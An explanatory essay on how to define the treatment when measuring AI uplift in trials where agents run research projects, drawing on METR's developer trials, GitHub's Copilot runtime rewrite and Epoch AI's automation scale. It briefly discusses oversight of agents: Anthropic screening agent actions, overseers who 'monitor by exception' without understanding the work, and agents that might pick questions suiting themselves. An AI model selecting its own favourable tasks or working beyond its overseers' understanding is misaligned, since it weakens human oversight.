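# Defining the treatment in controlled comparisons when AI agents run research projects themselves

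## Controlled comparisons of AI tools, and what changes when agents run the project

A controlled comparison measures the effect of something by comparing results with and without it, while keeping other circumstances as alike as possible. Medical researchers test drugs this way, and researchers who study AI use the same method to find out whether an AI tool makes people faster or better at their work. Companies that build AI have a special interest in the answer because their own staff use AI to build the next systems.

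Controlled comparisons were simple to set up when a person did the work and the experimenter could provide or withhold the AI tool. AI developers now also give whole projects to agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal using tools such as code execution. For these projects, it is much less obvious what the experimenter should compare.

### One researcher and forty tasks

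Suppose a researcher has forty small tasks, such as repairing a training script or plotting the results of an experiment. Before each task, she draws the next card from a shuffled pack of forty, and works with an AI tool if the card is one of the twenty marked "AI" and without it otherwise. In this invented example, she averages six hours on the tasks with the tool and nine hours on the others.

The treatment is the exact arrangement whose effect she wants to measure, here her own work with that version of that tool. The comparator is what she measures it against, her own work without the tool. It stands in for the counterfactual, what would have happened otherwise. The unit is what the cards assign to one arrangement or the other, here a single task. Uplift is the ratio of output with AI to output under the comparator. In 180 hours she would finish thirty tasks with the tool and twenty without,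 so the uplift is 1.5.

Other writers use that last word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards for such studies, collects several conflicting uses. The research institute RAND means any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute means the help that AI might give to people with harmful aims. The word also suggests improvement, whereas a ratio is neutral and falls below one if the tool slows people down.

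The cards matter because she does each task only once. If she repairs a script with the tool in five hours, she can't learn how long that script would have taken her without it. Random assignment gets around this by making the two groups of tasks alike on average, in difficulty and in every other feature, including those nobody recorded. A difference in the results then reflects the treatment rather than an earlier difference between the groups, as the glossary in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains. Luck can still put more hard tasks in one group, though this matters less as the number of tasks grows.

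Now suppose she chooses when to use the tool, and it has no effect. She uses it for the short tasks, which take four hours each with or without it, and does the long ones, which take ten hours each, without it. Her records show an uplift of 2.5 only because the tasks she did without the tool were longer.

An experiment with random assignment is a randomised controlled trial, and the evaluation group METR has run such trials with software developers. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for reporting the result, which covers the people and tasks, the access to AI, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the outcome, the counterfactual and the period. Using this template, she would claim roughly that working with the tool raised her output on small repair and plotting tasks by about half over eight weeks, compared with working without it. The guidelines treat a claim's failure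 to fit the template as a sign that it goes beyond the evidence.

### Why a developer cannot just watch its own progress

According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a developer can use data on how much AI adds to its research to judge whether human review is keeping up with what AI produces, and to decide whether to spend more on safety research and oversight. Scores on standard tests are a poor substitute for this data. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how directly those scores translate into productivity in a real workplace, and that most of the tests cover software engineering and leave out finding and choosing research ideas.

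The speed of progress is no better a guide, because AI models also improve when a company buys more computing power, hires more people or has better ideas. OpenAI's recent results show how hard these causes are to separate. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text. OpenAI published losses of this kind for thirteen models, tested on text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses and found a bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

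The bend in the curve could have a cause other than AI agents. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and put idle computing power to use. The commenter doesn't insist that this is what happened, only that it should be the default explanation until there is a better one. That seems right, because the curve would bend in much the same way under either account.

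It is also unclear whether coding agents have sped up progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024 by the writer nostalgebraist, discusses an index that merges many capability tests into one scale. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, when agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Coding agents may have caused Anthropic's speedup, or Anthropic may have made the same gains from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had made a year earlier. nostalgebraist acknowledges that the data are sparse and noisy, and they are not enough to show which explanation is right.

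Even with access to a company's internal records, evaluators can remain unsure how much AI contributed. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a good deal of confidential evidence, but much of what Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain. Estimating AI's contribution requires a credible account of what would have happened in the same company without it, as well as records of what happened with it. A controlled comparison is the most direct way to get that account.

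### Assistance and autonomous work

The researcher with the forty cards receives assistance, meaning that she does the project and AI helps with parts of it. In autonomous work, agents do the project, while a person called the overseer sets their goal, reviews their work and can correct or stop them. The agents and the overseer form an agent-plus-overseer team.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's shift from AI tools to agents. Until 2025, staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots. They then began using agents that could write and edit whole files. By 2026, agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents, while engineers directed and reviewed. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI's role could range from only suggesting hypotheses to teams of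 artificial researchers carrying out every stage.

Anthropic describes an April 2026 project that AI agents ran largely by themselves. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The problem, an open one in AI safety, was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

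The ratio of these two percentages, about 4.2, means very little, even though they look like the two sides of a trial. Two people working ordinary hours for a week put in some eighty hours, a tenth of the agents' total, and both results come from a single problem. The agents' work is still impressive, but it doesn't yield an uplift until someone decides how to compare agent hours and computing costs with weeks of human work.

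A more basic difficulty is that removing the agents leaves the overseer with a goal but nobody doing the project, whereas the researcher with the cards can still do her task without the tool, only more slowly. *Principles and Guidelines* defines its trials as experiments that randomise human participants to different kinds of access to AI, and acknowledges that more autonomous systems may change the relation between people and AI in ways its framework cannot fully anticipate.

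### GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot software

A large software engineering project from 2026 illustrates the difficulty. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, sells a family of AI coding products named Copilot. These products run on a program called the runtime, which manages the agents' sessions, tools and calls to AI models. GitHub moved the runtime from the programming language TypeScript to Rust, partly so that other software could embed it directly.

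Stephen Toub, a senior engineer at Microsoft, led the migration and described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex (2026), summarizes the accounts of the project, which produced more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with a team supporting him. The AI bill was about $120,000, and Toub put his own time at roughly three weeks. He estimated that before agents the job would have taken a team a year or two.

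GitHub replaced the code piece by piece and kept releasing new versions throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests (proposed changes that are reviewed before they join the main code) over about 14.5 weeks. For one component, Toub had fifteen agent sessions working on separate branches of the code (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*), and the existing end-to-end tests ran against the replacement code all along.

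The rewrite was engineering, which differs from research in important ways. Engineer's Codex observes that a rewrite suits agents because the old program serves as the specification. The new program should do what the old one did, and tests can check much of that. A research project has no finished original to copy, and a well-run experiment can end in a useful negative result. Still, the rewrite resembles autonomous work, and its figures are the kind developers quote when describing what agents have done for them. Estimating uplift from those figures requires settling three things.

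One question is what exactly the treatment was. GitHub advertised the Copilot runtime's migration to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", which Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls true in a narrow sense. The engineer, Toub, had teammates who reviewed the work and built the code through which other programs call the runtime. The arrangement also included Toub's unusual experience, a large set of existing tests and a budget that allowed many sessions to run at once. Another company could buy the same agents and have none of the rest, so it matters whether the agents or the whole arrangement produced the result.

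The unit of analysis could be the whole rewrite, which gives one observation, or the pull request, which gives 128, though later changes built on earlier ones. It could also be the engineer or the team. This choice affects what goes into the calculation, as does the decision about whose time to count. In calendar time, 14.5 weeks instead of one to two years is a gain of between 3.6 and 7.2 times. The gain in working time depends on the team's size and the teammates' share of the work, both of which are invented here for illustration. If a team of six had done the rewrite the old way, it would have taken 312 to 624 person-weeks. Compared with Toub's three weeks alone, that is a gain of between 104 and 208 times. Adding thirty person-weeks for his teammates reduces the gain to between about 9 and 19 times. The same rewrite can therefore appear as a fourfold gain or a two-hundredfold one, and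 neither figure accounts for the $120,000.

The estimate that the work would have taken a "year or two" without agents comes from the engineer who led the project. He was well placed to judge, but the estimate is untested because nobody gave the same job to a second team without agents. Without agents, the project might not have been done at all. According to GitHub's own summary of Toub's post, a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents", and in a passage that Downie quotes, Toub writes that agents "made an entire category of project feasible".

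Anthropic reports a similar case from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic cites this as work that would not have been done without AI. If the same is true of GitHub's rewrite, then without agents GitHub would have kept its TypeScript runtime and continued adding features to it, and no team would have spent a year or two rewriting it.

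## How trials of assisted researchers stop working

GitHub had only an engineer's estimate of how long its rewrite would have taken without agents. In 2025 METR ran two trials that replaced such estimates with measurements, using software developers' everyday tasks. Like the researcher with the forty cards, METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The first trial gave a clear answer, but METR judged the results of the second unreliable, partly because the developers had begun to work with agents.

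### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. The researchers recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

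Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and where possible split up any that would take more than two hours. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. This order kept the coin flip from influencing which tasks were listed. Several earlier studies had instead counted lines of code or pull requests, but AI can raise both counts without any more work getting done, for instance by producing wordier code.

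On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They logged their own time on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. METR told them to count only active time, so time spent waiting for a review was excluded.

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. After an adjustment for forecast difficulty, tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, which is an uplift of about 0.84 as a ratio of output. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in time, the range of effects that fit the data allowing for chance, was 2% to 39%.

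Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Their estimate differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points.

The slowdown Becker and colleagues measured is now out of date. It came from developers who knew their code very well using early-2025 tools, and the study found moderate evidence that AI slowed them more on familiar kinds of task. The way the study measured time is of more lasting interest. It worked because developers were busy with a task for nearly all of the time it took. In 44 recorded tasks with AI allowed, they spent only about 4% of the time waiting for the AI's output.

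### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers working in 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Pay fell to $50 an hour.

| Trial and developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
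|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the late-2025 intervals include zero, so the data would be consistent with no effect even if nothing had gone wrong. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers these results very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

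METR's main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials might reduce this problem.

METR would have had other problems even if all participants had been willing, because agents do more of the work on their own. Developers lost track of how long each task took, chose different tasks, and produced different finished work. At the time, METR thought these problems were less severe than refusal, but they grow as agents take on more of a project, and paying participants will not remove them.

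### Timing one task among several

Some developers told METR that they had trouble reporting time per task because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. For example, suppose a developer has three tasks that would each take her four hours by hand. She starts at nine, spends twenty minutes briefing an agent on each task, and has all three agents running by ten. Each agent works for three hours. She then reviews the results one after another, taking forty minutes for each, and finishes at 2.20 p.m.

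A task took 4 hours 20 minutes on average from the start of its briefing to the end of its review. By hand it took four hours, so the uplift was 0.92. But the researcher completed twelve hours' worth of work in 5 hours 20 minutes, an uplift of 2.25. Measured by her attention, the uplift was 4, because she gave each task only one hour.

METR's rule of counting only active time gives the figure of 4. That figure is right if she did other useful work between 10.00 and 12.20 and lost nothing by switching tasks. If she spent that time reading the news, 2.25 is closer. The right figure depends on what she did outside the three tasks, which a timesheet for those tasks doesn't record.

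When a trial randomly assigns each task to be done with or without AI, a researcher may work on a no-AI task while her agents run. The agents' questions and results will interrupt her, so the no-AI task takes longer than it otherwise would. This makes the tasks with AI look better by comparison.

Researchers had not agreed on how to define task time even for simpler tools. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, found that 84 of 128 organisational and process measures concerned time. The studies defined and reported task completion time so differently that a reader can usually compare only whether it rose or fell.

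Elapsed time has its own weakness, because much of a research project is spent waiting for things that agents can't speed up. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, ran a two-hour exercise in which three colleagues planned their work as if they had agents capable of tasks that take a person about 200 hours. In the exercise, people spent their time understanding results, checking work and setting priorities. Kwa then sketched a six-week future project in which the agents worked for about eight hours. Experiments, contractors and reviewers took up most of the rest.

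In this sketch, an agent sets up the experiments in three hours, which would have taken at least two weeks in 2024. If everything else had to wait for the setup, the whole project would have taken about eight weeks in 2024, compared with six with the agent. Measured by elapsed time, the uplift would be only about 1.3, even though setup time fell from weeks to hours. The figures come from role play, but the same arithmetic applies to any project that must wait for its experiments.

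### Different tasks and different finished work

Developers in the late-2025 trial also told METR that agents had led them to attempt more of the tasks that agents do well. Having developers list their tasks before random assignment doesn't prevent this, because they write the lists knowing that agents exist. The lists may match neither the work they would have chosen if AI didn't exist nor the work they now do outside the trial, so it is hard to say what work the average time saving applies to.

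Some developers also said that the quality of their finished code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. A comparison of times is fair only if the products are equivalent. In the early-2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, which hints at this problem, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Kwa (2026) looked at the ten developers who had finished tasks under both conditions and estimated that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI. The extra lines might be useful features or padding, and completion times can't show which, so somebody has to judge all the finished work by the same standard.

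Some of the extra work may also fall on colleagues whose time nobody is recording. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (2026), a study of people who build software engineering agents, one practitioner warned that AI "may create large amounts of garbage and burden other developers". Measuring code volume instead of hours doesn't help. One organisation in the study went from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, and had no way to work out what the increase was worth.

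### Estimating time saved from transcripts

If people won't work without AI, an experimenter can record what they do with it and estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. METR tried this in February 2026, using 5,305 session transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Seven members of METR's technical staff had generated the transcripts in January.

METR measured how long each person spent with the agent each day by adding up the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. An AI model then read condensed transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of that day's work, leaving out failed attempts, abandoned requests and time spent setting up agents. Dividing this estimate by the time spent with the agent gives a time savings factor, which ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across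 the seven people.

METR regards the time savings factor as a soft upper bound on uplift. In an invented example, a researcher spends four hours in a day working with agents, and the AI judge estimates that the results would have taken forty hours of manual work. Her time savings factor is 10, but three corrections lower it.

1. The judge's estimate is probably too long. METR had human estimates for 34 transcripts, and in most cases the judge's was higher. The judge imagines a general engineer, whereas staff are quick at the work they specialise in. It also tends to assume success when a user simply quits a session. If the work would really have taken her thirty hours, the factor falls to 7.5.
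2. She would not have done some of the work by hand at all. In a sample of eight pull requests by one METR employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. Suppose it accounts for fifteen of the researcher's thirty hours, and that she would have given up only three hours of her ordinary work to get it. The results are then worth eighteen hours, and the factor is 4.5.
3. The transcripts cover only part of her day. She also spends four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. Her eight-hour day has therefore produced what 22 hours would have produced without AI, an uplift of 2.75.

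The upper bound on savings is only approximate, because the researcher might gain even more from AI on work that these transcripts don't record. The measure of time spent is also rough. Half an hour of reading an agent's results without typing counts as zero, while one short message counts as ten minutes. Leaving out this reading time makes the savings look larger, and the error will grow as people type less and review more.

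Running agents in parallel strongly affects the factor. If someone sends messages to three agents within the same ten minutes, METR counts those ten minutes once but credits the person with the work of all three agents. The employee with the highest factor, 11.62, ran an average of 2.32 main agents at a time. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52, with factors between 2.11 and 6.34. METR suggests that its earlier trial, which timed issues one at a time, may have understated what AI can do, and recommends that future trials let people work on several issues at once or give them larger ones.

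That is sensible advice, but seven people are too few to establish that running more agents caused the larger savings. The employee with the largest savings also used Claude Code for more than eleven hours on an average active day, compared with one to four hours for the others. METR adds that the extra tasks people complete in parallel may be worth less.

### Why speed and value part

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about speed and value separately. It asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was three times as long. It asked about value in three ways, one of which was how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers on value were between 1.4 and 2.

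AI can increase people's measured speed by more than it increases the value of their work, because people choose different work once some tasks take less time. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website. Suppose she spends four hours of a forty-hour week on it, and it would have taken thirty times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 36 hours plus 120, or 156 hours, so she appears to be 3.9 times as fast. But her research has hardly sped up, and she had never thought the website worth 120 hours of her time.

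METR (2026) shows how to put limits on the gain in value. In its example, an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. When AI halves the time for a pull request, she writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%.

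The true gain in value is between 33% and 50%. The 33% figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of shifting her effort towards pull requests now that they take less time. The 50% figure is too high because it values the additional pull requests at the time they used to take, and she did not think they were worth that much time. The gap between the two figures widens as AI gets faster. If the time to write a pull request falls from five hours to one, and value depends equally on both kinds of work, the gain is 67% measured on the old tasks and 200% measured on the new ones, while value rises by 124%.

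The upper limit is almost useless for work that nobody did before. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that time saved can then overstate value by any factor. If the work had been worth more than the labour it used to require, somebody would have done it already, so the value of that labour is only an upper limit, and the work may be worth far less. They call such jobs "Cadillac tasks". One of them started building personal apps when Claude Code could produce a working one in a single attempt, and doesn't regard the months of labour saved as a massive gain in productivity. Kwa lists similar work at METR, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If GitHub would never have spent a "year or two" of team labour on its rewrite, that figure is likewise only an upper limit on what the rewrite was worth.

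This reasoning depends on people knowing where AI helps them and spending their time accordingly. That is doubtful, because the developers in the early-2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

The survey also has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The answers about value are still guesses, though asking about it is an improvement because it is closer to what an AI company wants to know.

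### Signs that a timing trial no longer fits

Giving every participant the same task removes some of these difficulties. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours of active time to make a script for training an AI model run faster. Each used one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't pick tasks to suit the agent, the script's running time gave a common measure of success, and nobody had to work without AI.

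The drawback is that the result compares one model with another on a single task, so it doesn't measure uplift over working without AI. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) also objects that trials with set tasks don't show how developers use agents on their own work. Experimenters who want to study that work will still be tempted to time people's own tasks, and should run a small pilot first to check whether the times mean anything.

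The pilot should measure both active time and elapsed time. In the early-2025 trial, two measures of time gave similar results. On the tasks with usable recordings, developers' own logs showed a slowdown of 24%, and the length of the screen recordings showed 25%. If active and elapsed time now give very different uplifts, or if the hours logged for separate tasks add up to more than the working day, time per task is no longer a usable outcome. It is also a bad sign if participants do no-AI tasks while agents work on the AI-allowed tasks.

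Before randomization, the experimenter can ask participants whether they would do each task if AI were unavailable. If many answers are "no", time saved will overstate AI's value. A task list that differs from the participant's work outside the trial is also a warning sign.

Reviewers can provide another check on whether participants' hours capture the full effort. In the early-2025 trial, changes after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 minutes without, a difference that could be due to chance. The hours are no longer an adequate measure if this gap is large, if the burden on colleagues who review the work grows, or if the finished work differs so much in scope or testing that reviewers can tell which tasks involved AI.

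The clearest sign that a trial has stopped working is a task assigned to be done without AI that the participant could not finish within the trial, or would never have started. Randomly assigning tasks then no longer compares a faster and a slower way of doing the same work, and the experimenter needs to randomize a larger unit, such as a project or a team.

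## Writing down the treatment

Suppose a company takes this step and randomly assigns half of its projects to teams that will use AI agents. "Uses AI agents" is too vague to define the treatment, because teams could use them in very different ways. One overseer might give a single agent one attempt and read all of its code, while another might run two hundred agents for a month and look only at the result that an automatic check ranks highest. If the company counts both as the same treatment, it can still estimate an effect, but nobody will know which arrangement to copy to reproduce it.

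### Hidden versions

Statisticians define a treatment's effect on a project as the difference between the results the project would have with the treatment and with the comparator. This definition assumes that the project has only one possible result with the treatment. The statistician Donald Rubin made the assumption explicit in the 1980s and named it the stable unit treatment value assumption. It requires that one project's treatment does not affect another project's result, and that the treatment has no hidden versions that would lead to different results. Versions can still differ in ways that don't affect the result, such as the colour of an agent's terminal window, but a difference in the agent's ability to run experiments matters a great deal.

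The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made the title of *Does Water Kill?* (2016) deliberately vague. Water kills people who drown in it and saves people who are dying of thirst, so the question has no answer until someone specifies what water, how much, how people come into contact with it and what the alternative is. In Hernán's view, a description is detailed enough once experts agree that any remaining vagueness would not change the answer, though they may be wrong. Researchers are still learning which details matter with AI agents, so it is prudent to write down more than seems necessary.

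In *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2013), Tyler VanderWeele and Hernán worked out what a study estimates when versions of the treatment differ. In an invented trial, the outcome is an accepted result, meaning one that reviewers, applying the same standard to every arm, judge fit to use or build on. People working without agents get an accepted result in 40% of projects. Half of the agent projects use a strong version of the treatment, with the newest model and ten attempts, and 70% of them succeed. The other half use a weak version, with an older model and one attempt, and 30% succeed.

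The average for the agent projects is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30, or 50%, so agents appear to add ten percentage points, but the strong version adds thirty and the weak one takes away ten. At another company, where nine projects in ten use the weak version, the average would be 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70, or 34%, and agents would appear to lower the success rate by six points.

The ten-point figure estimates the effect of telling teams to use agents and letting them settle on versions as they did in this trial. A company that plans to continue the same way may want that estimate. But the figure doesn't estimate the effect of either version on its own, and it won't hold once teams learn which version works and the mix changes.

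Recording which version each project used helps, but the versions may have been used on different kinds of projects. If overseers saved the strong version for the hardest projects, its 70% success rate is lower than it would have been on typical ones, and its real advantage is larger than the gap between 70% and 30%. To compare the versions afterwards, an analyst has to adjust for everything that influenced both the choice of version and the result. It is easier to fix one version in advance, or to assign the versions at random too.

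### What to fix in advance

The specification should give the model's exact version and settings, not just its family name. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, as a successor to Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research tasks, the new model scored 52.6% and the old one 24.7%, each with a standard error of about four points, according to Anthropic figures reported by R&D World. A trial that recorded only "Claude Fable" could mix these two very different treatments. Even identical settings don't guarantee an identical amount of work. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as much output per task as Fable 5.

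The model works inside scaffolding, the software that gives it instructions, memory and tools and divides work among several agents. The scaffolding and any materials that make the agents' work easier to check, such as the existing tests in GitHub's rewrite, need version numbers as well.

Computing power needs two limits, one on the inference compute that runs the agents and one on the experiment compute they use for training runs and tests. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. An overseer with that budget can have many agents explore a problem at once, which an overseer with $200 a day can't do. Agents with plenty of experiment compute can test ideas that agents with less would have to guess about. Whether the comparator gets the same budgets is a separate decision.

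The number of attempts can change the result more than the choice of model. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so the true gain is smaller. Somebody also has to recognise the good attempt. Suppose an automatic check passes every good attempt and a quarter of the bad ones. On average, two good and two bad attempts out of ten will pass, so a random choice among them will be right only about half the time. A careful overseer might do better, so the specification has to state who picks and what information they have. The reviewers who judge the final results shouldn't do the picking, because that would help one arm.

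Permissions cover what agents may do without asking, such as using the internet, starting training runs, changing shared code or reading other projects' files. Chan and colleagues count AI permission lists among the easiest measures for companies to start tracking. Safeguards belong here too. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic screens every action by agents on its main internal platform before they carry it out. In August 2026 the screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A company that switched off its screening for a trial would not be testing its normal practice.

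Choosing the research question is a substantial part of research, and companies still largely leave it to people, as Anthropic did in its April 2026 project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Agents that receive a clear question and an automatic score have had some of the hardest work done for them. If they could choose their own questions, they might choose ones that suit them, as METR's developers did when they picked tasks. The simplest safeguard is to write all the questions before randomly assigning any of them.

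The kind of project also matters, because an effect measured on one kind of work may not carry over to another. In the OpenAI figures that Udinmwen reports, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

An overseer who answers the agents' questions once a week helps them much less than one who redirects them every morning. The specification should therefore state what the overseer may do, when she may do it and what experience she needs. It should also require her to log her hours. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a stage of AI adoption in which people steer hundreds or thousands of agents "by intent and monitor by exception". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote this description and object that nobody at that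 stage checks that people understand the work. "Exception" is also too vague for a trial, because it could mean a safety alert, an overspent budget or three days without progress, and each would bring the overseer in at a different point.

Bodkin and colleagues propose that the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they fix the problem. A company that adopted such audits would also change its treatment, since overseers would have to spend more time studying what the agents did.

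Finally, a stopping rule sets when a project ends and when it counts as a failure. Without one, an overseer can keep the agents running until something works. Each extra week is like another attempt, so the success rate depends on her patience and budget as well as on the agents.

### Epoch AI's automation scale

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a scale that some people may want to use as a single rating of how much of the work AI does, in place of all this detail. The paper comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and is modeled on O\*NET, a database that breaks down about 1,000 jobs in the US economy into tasks. The O\*NET tasks for computer scientists are too broad to track the automation of AI research, so three Epoch AI researchers drew up their own list of over sixty tasks and grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle. The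 category for running systems, for example, includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working.

The researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 according to how far they thought current AI automates it.

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI contributes nothing |
| 1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
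| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, but a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

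Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and invites others to find better ways of making them, for instance with companies' internal tests.

Anthropic has adopted the scale to inform the public about its own research, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, up from 1% in March, and over 90% of the work is at "AI collaborates" or higher. The scale defines leading as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", with a person who supervises, corrects the course and approves the outputs. Reuters reported that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the work Anthropic measured, so more than 64% of the work must have been at "collaborates".

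That is a very rapid change in who does the work at Anthropic, but it doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show how much work the company would have finished without Claude. A share of work also depends on the weight given to each task. In a hypothetical company, AI leads five of twenty tasks, and those five used to take a tenth of the staff's time. AI's share is 25% if every task counts equally, but 10% if tasks are weighted by the staff time they used to take.

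Two projects with the same rating can still be different treatments. Suppose two teams both want a better method for filtering training data. In one, a single agent makes one attempt with $500 of inference compute, and the overseer reads its code and checks its main experiment before approving the result. In the other, a hundred agents make forty attempts for $80,000, software selects the best, and the overseer approves it after reading a one-page summary. Both projects fit the definition of "leads", which, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, doesn't require the person to understand the work. The definition also sets no limit on money or attempts. The two teams would probably differ in how often they succeed and how many errors they miss.

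Because the scale applies to tasks, a single rating for a whole project also hides differences in what the overseer does. If AI writes the experiment code autonomously (5) but plays only a marginal part in choosing the next experiment (1), the project averages 3. A project in which AI collaborates on both tasks also averages 3, but its overseer does quite different work. Epoch AI's list is more useful as an appendix to the specification, with a separate rating for each task, so that readers can see which parts of the project people kept for themselves.

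### When the arrangement changes midway

Even a careful specification can fail once a project is under way. Drug trials have a similar problem when patients stop taking the drug or start taking another one too. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, addressed this problem in 2019 in E9(R1), an addendum to its statistical guidelines. Researchers who follow the addendum define their estimand, a precise description of the effect the trial is meant to estimate. It covers the treatment, the population, the outcome, the way of summarising the difference between the arms, and a plan for intercurrent events. These are events after the start of treatment that change what the outcome means or prevent anyone from measuring it.

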